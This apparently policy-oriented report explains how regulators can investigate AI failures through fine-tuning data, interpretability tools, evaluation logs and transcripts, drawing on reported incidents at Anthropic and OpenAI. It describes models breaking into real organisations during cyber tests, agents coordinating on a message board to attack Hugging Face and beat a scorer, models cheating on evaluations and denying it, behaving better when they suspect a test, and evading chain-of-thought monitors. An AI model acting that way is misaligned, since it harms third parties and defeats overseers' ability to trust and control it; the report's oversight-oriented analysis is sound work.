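A case about honesty might be more useful to a regulator. Anthropic's testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. An investigator with only the log could suspect that the model had set out to hide the calculator's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and deception appeared in them only when the model gave its answer. The team interpreted this as the model registering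 a mismatch rather than planning to deceive. Another method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, also indicated that the model's earlier calculation had outweighed the calculator's result.

Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be reasoning about a grader without putting any of that reasoning in its text. The model had used a programming shortcut that its instructions prohibited, then added a line to its code saying it had not. OpenAI has likewise used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to emergent misalignment.

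Karvonen and colleagues question how much these tools contributed. They described four of Anthropic's cases, without the causes, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations of each. In every case, the cause Anthropic reported was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the language switching, the less successful model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. An investigator with good guesses and the right to search the fine-tuning data might therefore have found the faulty translations without any internal tool. Internal evidence is much harder to replace in the calculator case, because there was no data to search and the competing explanations concerned what happened inside the model.

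For most incidents, a regulator will learn more from the fine-tuning data, a large number of queries and full control over the text that the model receives than from interpretability tools. The regulator's request should specify that control, because an ordinary chat window doesn't allow user sampling or text completion, even though neither needs access to the model's internals. Interpretability tools are most useful for deciding between explanations that predict the same outputs, such as whether a model behaved well in a replay because it was safe or because it had recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such recognition in transcripts where the model never mentioned being tested. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. In a sample of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude Code, their method flagged two, both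 conversations about designing tests.

### How interpretability tools mislead

Natural language autoencoders produce fluent descriptions of a model's "thoughts" that are easy to mistake for a record of them, but the descriptions often make plainly false claims about the input text. Given a text on Korean history, one named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in broad themes than in details, and in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They could test this approach only on claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what a model represented. An investigator should not quote a single striking sentence from such a tool as though the model had written it.

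Feature names are also interpretations, as shown by the feature that responded to both chemistry and planted biases. Before relying on a feature's name, an investigator should read a sample of the texts the name was based on.

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a probe for lying catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If a regulator runs it on 10,000 replies, of which 20 are lies, it will flag about 18 lies and 499 honest replies, so only 3.5% of the flagged replies are lies. The flagged replies are still worth reading, but using their total, 517, as an estimate of how often the chatbot lied would overstate the number of lies about 26 times.

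Steering comes closest to an experiment, because the investigator changes something inside the model and measures the effect. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Opus 4.6's plan for a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and steered the model with the edit, the rhyme changed about half the time. This is evidence that the representation affects the output. But strong enough steering can also produce behaviour that would never have occurred otherwise, such as the false admissions under honesty steering. Making a model behave badly by steering it therefore does not show what caused the original failure.

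A finding from inside the model is therefore a lead. To turn it into evidence of a cause, the investigator has to use it to make a prediction and test that another way, such as by replaying the input with one change or retraining without the suspect data. Suppose an autoencoder's description of the housing association's agent as it read the invoice mentions "an instruction from the user", which seems to explain why the agent obeyed the hidden text. The investigator should run the same tool on invoices with hidden instructions that the agent ignored. If the phrase appears just as often in those descriptions, it doesn't explain the payment.

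## Evaluation logs: what the developer tested and knew

After finding the cause of a failure, an investigator still has to find out whether the developer could have prevented it. The main evidence is in the developer's evaluation logs, which can show whether the failure was foreseeable and whether it appeared in a test before release. Together with records of the company's decisions, the logs can also show who saw the failure and who released the model anyway.

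In the invented case of the health chatbot that tells people to stop taking prescribed medicine, the fine-tuning records might explain how the model learned to give this advice, but only the test records could show that it gave the same advice two months before launch.

### Summaries, scores and transcripts

The public usually sees only a summary of a developer's tests, often in a system card, the report published with a new model. Even when outsiders do the testing, the developer may influence the wording. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this arrangement, but a regulator would also want the first draft. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of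 a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

Scores contain more detail than the summary, and transcripts contain more still. Suppose the health chatbot's developer tests it on 1,000 conversations and it passes 980. The system card reports a 98% pass rate, above the company's 95% threshold for release.

The scores for individual conversations show that 18 of the 20 failures came from 24 conversations in which people with epilepsy mentioned that they had not had a seizure for months. The chatbot failed 75% of these and 0.2% of the rest. The transcripts show that it had told these people they could stop taking their tablets, and that the scoring software had passed any answer that recommended seeing a doctor. In four of the six conversations in this group that passed, the chatbot told the person to stop now and mention it at the next appointment, so the real failure rate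 in the group was 22 out of 24, or 92%. Correcting those four scores lowers the overall pass rate only to 97.6%, which is still above the threshold.

A regulator should ask for the score of every run, the category of each test and the instructions given to the scorer. It should then read the transcripts of all the failures, if there are few enough, and a random sample of the passes.

Real scores can be wrong in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. Asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace checking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five of the leading models AISI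 tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it.

Even a transcript can mislead someone who reads it quickly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating and suspecting that the grader had bugs. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its code. A reader has to compare the model's account of its work with the work itself.

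### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results.

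Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords or similar credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
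- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the connection was open. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner, and that both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

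The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for up to three months. Once it looked, it found all three incidents in a day. A stored transcript proves only that a company could have known about a failure. To prove that someone did know, an investigator needs a comment on the transcript, a message about it, or a record of who opened it.

A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so searching every transcript for a specific sign, such as a public web address, works much better.

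Anthropic's first search, in July, was also incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, reports a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The July search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR's investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training. Software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A regulator that had accepted the July count would have had the wrong total and dated the first break-in three months too late, so regulators should ask how a company chose which records to search.

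Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, on the grounds that Claude believed its targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's reasoning text. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

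Whether Anthropic should have foreseen the incidents is harder to settle. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, but its system cards had described milder forms. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for price-fixing in a business test. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted area. These records support a finding that the company knew of the tendency, but not that it expected a break-in. The open connection is easier to judge, because checking it required no understanding of the model.

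### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition that someone may be testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation during one of AISI's pre-release tests. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says this happened in 96% of cases.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction and argues that Anthropic has published too little about how awareness changes behavior. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for test awareness in its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model connected signs of awareness to a concrete choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found little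 or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

In a small experiment, peralice measured the effect directly by adding one line to a task that tempted models to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the comparison is easy to repeat.

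A difference of that size could make a test almost useless for predicting a model's behaviour with real users. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it does not suspect a test and 7% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of the developer's runs, the measured rate will be:

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8%

The developer could honestly report 8% for a model that cheats four times as often in ordinary use.

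When a model believes it is being tested, its good behaviour is weakened as evidence more than its bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The paper investigates an incident in AISI's own testing in which Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people. In simulated replications, the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

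Improvements between models are also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

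UK AISI has built a tool that makes tests look more like ordinary use. A regulator can also ask the developer how often its models mentioned being tested, and request results from the same test run with and without obvious signs that it is a test.

### Records that show who knew

A test result becomes evidence of knowledge only when other records connect it to a person and a date.

| Record | What it can show | What to check |
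|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Who approved the model, when, and which results they had | Whether their briefing left out failures that testers had reported |
| Risk assessment | Which failures the company thought possible, and how likely | Whether the company wrote it before or after deciding to release |
| Escalation thread | Who raised a problem, who received it, and what they did | Whether the discussion continued in calls or another messaging app |
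| Dissenting note | That someone warned against the release, and why | Whether anyone with authority read it and replied |
| Test plan | Which tests the company ran, postponed or dropped | The reason for dropping each one |

In the health chatbot case, a tester might have posted the epilepsy transcripts in a team chat on March 3, two days before the release committee met. If the committee saw only the 98% figure, it approved the release without information that others in the company had. An investigator would then ask who prepared the committee's briefing and whether that person had read the chat.

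Escalation records can also show that staff saw a warning and misjudged it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents weeks before the breach, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The useful evidence is what those staff could see at the time. Vague dissent, such as the GPT-4o testers' feeling that the model was slightly "off", is weaker evidence that a company foresaw a specific harm.

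The reasoning in a company's risk assessment may rest on tests that the reader can't see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on an internal report from August 2026. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. A regulator would need the underlying transcripts to check whether such a report describes the tests fairly.

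Dates matter because time for testing can be short. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release. If testers received the final version only a day before release, a lack of recorded concerns is weak evidence that the model was safe.

### Would demanding the logs discourage honest testing?

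If test records can become evidence against a company, its lawyers may advise staff to test less, write less down, or discuss failures only by phone. A developer that never looked for a problem would then face less legal risk than one that found it. This concern is reasonable. In the same week that OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents. The amount of testing that such demands prevent is hard to measure because there are no records of tests nobody ran.

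One reply is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal penalties if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, available only to auditors who follow established best practices and narrow enough to avoid a gap in liability. Extending the idea to a developer's own tests would require care, because if the protection covered everything a test revealed, a company could discover a dangerous fault, release the model anyway and use the test to avoid liability. A better rule would protect developers when they test for faults and report them, but not when they ignore what they find.

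Another reply is to limit how the regulator can use the records. For example, it could use them to find the cause and order repairs, but not pass them to other authorities or publish employees' names. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators could in some cases receive full audit reports while the public gets redacted ones. Stricter limits would protect candour better but could deprive injured people of their best evidence in court.

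Neither reply helps if a company can decide not to test. A legal duty to run certain tests and keep the transcripts would remove much of the advantage of not testing. Developers also need these records for their own use. Anthropic, for example, could not have found its four incidents without stored transcripts. The candour objection is therefore a good reason to restrict the publication of test records and their use in lawsuits, but it only weakly supports withholding relevant records from a regulator investigating a serious failure.

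### Dangerous material in the logs

The transcript of a successful cyber test may contain working attack code, and the transcript of a biological knowledge test may contain instructions that no one should circulate. The danger is greater when developers switch off safeguards to measure what the model can do, as Anthropic did in its cybersecurity tests. Transcripts may also contain real victims' passwords or data. Anthropic initially planned to publish only the PyPI transcript, lightly redacted, and held back the others to protect the organisations affected.

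An investigator can often do without the hazardous passages in a log. The sequence of actions and destinations, with the attack code removed, may be enough to establish that a model left its test environment. If the code is in dispute, a cleared specialist can read it on the developer's premises. The developer should mark each deletion and keep the original, because otherwise it could remove embarrassing passages along with hazardous ones.

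### How evaluation logs mislead

A test log may come from an early checkpoint that the developer trained further, so it may not describe the version that failed. The system around the model, such as its safeguards, may also differ. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, so a failure in a test without safeguards doesn't prove that the released product would have failed.

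A test may come back clean only because the developer ran it too few times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's cyber tests. At that rate, a developer that ran the test three times would have about an even chance of seeing no such actions.

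Once investigators know how a model failed, a single odd transcript from months earlier can look like an obvious warning. Before concluding that the developer ignored it, they should find out how many equally odd transcripts its staff were reading at the time, and how many of those were not followed by a failure.

Investigators can't read millions of transcripts, so they will often depend on AI to search them. The text can mislead the AI too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Before relying on a search that finds nothing, a regulator can test it by adding transcripts with known failures and counting how many it flags.

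## The outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them many transcripts but no training records and no way to run the main model, so their inquiry is a good test of how much an investigator can learn from transcripts alone.

### What happened

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, in environments that should have isolated them from the internet and from one another.

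Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for another way to pass found they could leave messages for one another on a shared server that OpenAI provided for installing software. METR counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board by July 13, of which about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of them were looking for information about OpenAI's scoring software so they could trick it.

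OpenAI says the agents used login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's site and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own tests until July 20, a day after an alert about suspicious activity on its systems.

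Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong method, so they tried to beat that check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check, and that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

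### The terms of the inquiry

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days at its offices, but spent six over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

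OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. It chose June 26 because an agent first gained administrator access to the software server that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. These dates excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement also ruled out questions about OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and how well the company responded.

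OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public. The researchers kept the right to describe the general terms. They stated at the top of the report that, except where the text said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The published version contains much less evidence than the private one, which quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

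METR also acknowledged that the researchers knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The researchers stand by their conclusions. A regulator that can compel access would have less reason to worry about whether developers would invite it back.

### What the records revealed

The researchers worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chain of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and about 63,000 were individual messages. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI employees in some depth and used about $400,000 of model time for the analysis.

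| Finding | Artifact behind it |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files | Message-board entries and transcripts |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts, which a model searched for signs of participation |
| Most agents joined to learn about the scoring software | Reasoning text of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour |
| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | Reasoning text in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts |
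| A few agents directed much of the others' work | Messages matched to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them |
| No agent tried to warn a human | Actions and reasoning text in all the transcripts |
| The scoring check did not exist | Information about how OpenAI had set up the test |

The agents' motive would have been very hard to establish without the reasoning text, because an agent seeking the answer to its own task and an agent trying to study the scoring software would both have searched Hugging Face for private data. In the reasoning text, 97 of the 100 agents showed interest in the scoring software, and that interest was the main motive for around 60. These counts are rough because a model did the sorting and the researchers had no time to check it carefully.

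The reasoning text also shows that the agents did not think the attack was part of the exercise. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

Transcripts can also help explain other records. OpenAI's timeline puts the first entry on the main board at 16:01 UTC on July 8, while METR dates the first message to about 23:00. The transcript of the agent that started the board probably explains the gap. It shows that the agent spent about seven hours testing what it could write to the server before asking other agents for help. An investigator with only the server's records could have mistaken those tests for the start of a conversation.

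### What the researchers could not find out

About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model that OpenAI locked away after the incident, so the researchers could not replay the failure to find out why the agents cooperated. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the board joined the attack. They might have joined because their tasks were impossible and they had run out of other ideas, or because messages from other agents drew them in. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would run the model on solvable and impossible tasks, with and without the board, and compare how often it attacked.

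The researchers had no training records either. An OpenAI employee told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents followed requests from strangers on the board. The agreed scope prevented the researchers from pursuing this.

The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and relied on OpenAI's staff to collect the data they asked for. They had only the company's word for some claims, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical was missing from the period before July 7, from which they saw a single transcript. By July 19, agents had gained administrator powers over the server that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out. An earlier copy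 would have removed most of that doubt.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for the actions in between. OpenAI told the researchers it could not reconstruct the missing times in the period available, so the researchers estimated them. Agents often saw the real time during a run, for example in a reply from a website, and the researchers spread the other actions evenly between those moments. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% within five minutes. But the worst was nine hours off, and the test could not measure errors well in stretches where agents rarely saw the time. The estimates are good enough to establish the order of the main events, but a regulator would need the original records to settle a dispute about the order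 of two actions a minute apart.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

During the first visit, on July 30 and 31, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. Its staff had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The researchers received the full message board only late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

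The researchers returned on August 5 and 6 to test how much of the activity their transcripts covered. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%. It concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

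OpenAI then invited the researchers back for August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from the two models involved that was dated July 7 to 13 and mentioned the message board's location on the server. The researchers drew another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author, but could not trace the last one. METR concluded that the agents in the new set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it because many had short gaps or ended early.

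The larger set greatly changed the account of the incident. After the second visit, the researchers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word in many messages, referred to a stage of some joint project. From the fuller transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The first set had been a reasonable choice for studying the break-in but was poorly suited to studying how the agents organised themselves.

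A regulator could use the same tracing test in almost any case with two sets of records. If a developer provides transcripts of an agent that sends emails, the regulator can pick 100 emails at random from the mail server and look for each one in the transcripts. The test misses any activity that isn't in the records being sampled. Tracing messages from the board could not reveal agents that communicated elsewhere. The researchers found some that had, for instance by sharing files through an outside service, but their other searches suggested that these agents were a small minority.

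### Relying on a model that took part

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, they would total about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on Sol.

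Sol made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had another analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the write-up might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

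METR found no instance of Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. This uncertainty matters more for the finding that agents very rarely wrote about hiding their actions from humans than for the number of messages on the board, because the finding depends much more on Sol's judgment and a sympathetic reader could easily get it wrong. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers, but if it used its own models for that search, its result supports the finding less strongly than it appears to.

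The researchers argue, plainly correctly, that they could not have done the work in six days without AI. But a regulator would do better to use at least two models from different developers and have people read the cases where the models disagree. An open-weight model could do the second reading on the machines of the developer under investigation, so no transcript would have to leave its premises.

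### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day the researchers published theirs. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand or checked its claims. It is most useful for the areas they had no access to, especially training.

OpenAI searched millions of past training and test runs and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. In another training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they were not meant to use. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more common overall, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose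 sharply.

The training records also support the employee's suggestion about collaboration. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that they learned to keep collaborating in settings where the tool was switched off. In May, during training, an agent that was missing a file it needed left a note on the software server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. This explanation is plausible, but as with the goblins, OpenAI reports no retraining experiment that would confirm it.

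OpenAI's test results add to the evidence about impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with hard tasks also tend to work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to take part, so the figures don't prove that frustration with an impossible task drove agents to the board.

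OpenAI's report is the main public source on what the company knew. An internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet around May 26. After an alert on June 27, on-call staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board, but let the tests continue. In early July, agents overloaded the server, and responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on July 7. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not at that time recognise the board's existence or the significance of the agents' communication. A regulator would want the messages that the May and June teams sent and the names of the recipients. The outside researchers could not ask for these because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope of their investigation.

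Some of OpenAI's reassurances are hard to check from outside. It reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and scaffolding. But OpenAI does not name the model it tested. By July 25 it had stopped all use of the model that did most of the damage, so the result may not apply to that model. OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An outside investigator could test this claim by running the monitor on the original transcripts, and then on an incident its designers had not studied.

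The two reports also conflict in places. METR found that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it studied, but OpenAI writes that none of the attempts at alteration it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The reports may refer to different logs, and a regulator could settle this by asking OpenAI to compare the altered transcripts with its original records.

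OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. The researchers were not allowed to investigate whether it was part of a wider pattern, but several OpenAI employees told them that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI's own training evidence also suggests a tendency that had been growing for some time, though the scale of the attack may well have been a fluke.

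### METR's fuller list, and its work at Anthropic

In a separate post, METR set out what a full independent investigation should cover. The technology news site The Decoder summarises it in two parts. The first covers the agents' behaviour and largely matches the questions that OpenAI accepted, but adds the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers root causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

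To answer the question about worse behaviour, investigators would have to run the model that failed. For the questions about training, they would need rewards, rollouts and checkpoints, and for the question about fixes, they would need the repaired model and enough usage to test it properly. METR estimates that an investigation this broad could take weeks or months, but accepts that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was a narrower one.

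Anthropic announced in September 2026 that METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's own break-ins during cybersecurity tests. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

Anthropic has also given METR wider access than the researchers had at OpenAI, where they had to ask staff for each set of data. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets METR's researchers use internal systems for safety reviews much as an employee would.

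Wide access does not guarantee a full public account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, although it covers a different subject, how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgment. A regulator could receive the unredacted version and check that judgment itself.

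### A useful precedent, but a narrow inquiry

METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The inquiry at OpenAI produced many such facts within a month. METR considers it an excellent precedent, and in some respects it was. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning while its own investigation was still going on, and its staff answered questions during a very busy period.

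OpenAI also twice invited the researchers back after they wrote that they had too little data. Their right to describe the limits of the evidence may have mattered as much as any formal right of access, because OpenAI could either supply more data or let the report appear with that warning.

The inquiry was still too narrow to serve as a model for a regulator. The researchers established in detail what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons, but could not determine why training had produced agents that behaved this way or whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier. The only public evidence on either point comes from OpenAI. OpenAI also chose the period the inquiry covered, which began on June 26. If it had begun in May, the researchers could have examined the first notes between agents and asked what the internal team that noticed them did next.

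## How a regulator can get access without taking a copy

The researchers who investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had to accept the company's limits because they had no legal right to its records. A regulator with the right powers can set the scope of its investigation itself. It also seldom needs to take the evidence away, because a developer can let investigators read records and run tests on its premises or servers.

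### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office handles most of this work.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the technical documents these developers must write under the Act, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. In each request, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This power is broad enough to cover transcripts, change histories and evaluation logs, as long as the Commission can explain why it needs them.

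The European Commission can also test a model directly, according to its *Article 92* page, if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if the AI Office is investigating a risk large enough to affect the whole EU (a "systemic risk"). The Commission may then request access through an API or other technical tools, "including source code".

The EU AI Act does not specify the other tools a regulator can use for access, but the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 lists several, including internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state. Investigators can get every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. An ordinary customer's rate limit could be such a constraint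 if the failure occurs once in 10,000 runs.

The list doesn't name training data, interaction logs or evaluation logs, so the Commission would do better to request those under Article 91. It would need both articles in most investigations, because a replay requires the recorded input as well as the model.

If the Commission has the developer stop logging the Commission's access, the developer can't work out from the queries what investigators suspect. But the Commission will then have no company record to support its findings if the developer disputes them, so investigators should keep their own complete log.

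Under the regulation, the Commission treats a file it can't use as not received, so a developer can't meet a deadline by sending unreadable logs. The Commission can also decide how and for how long a developer shares information in real time, which could show whether a repair keeps working.

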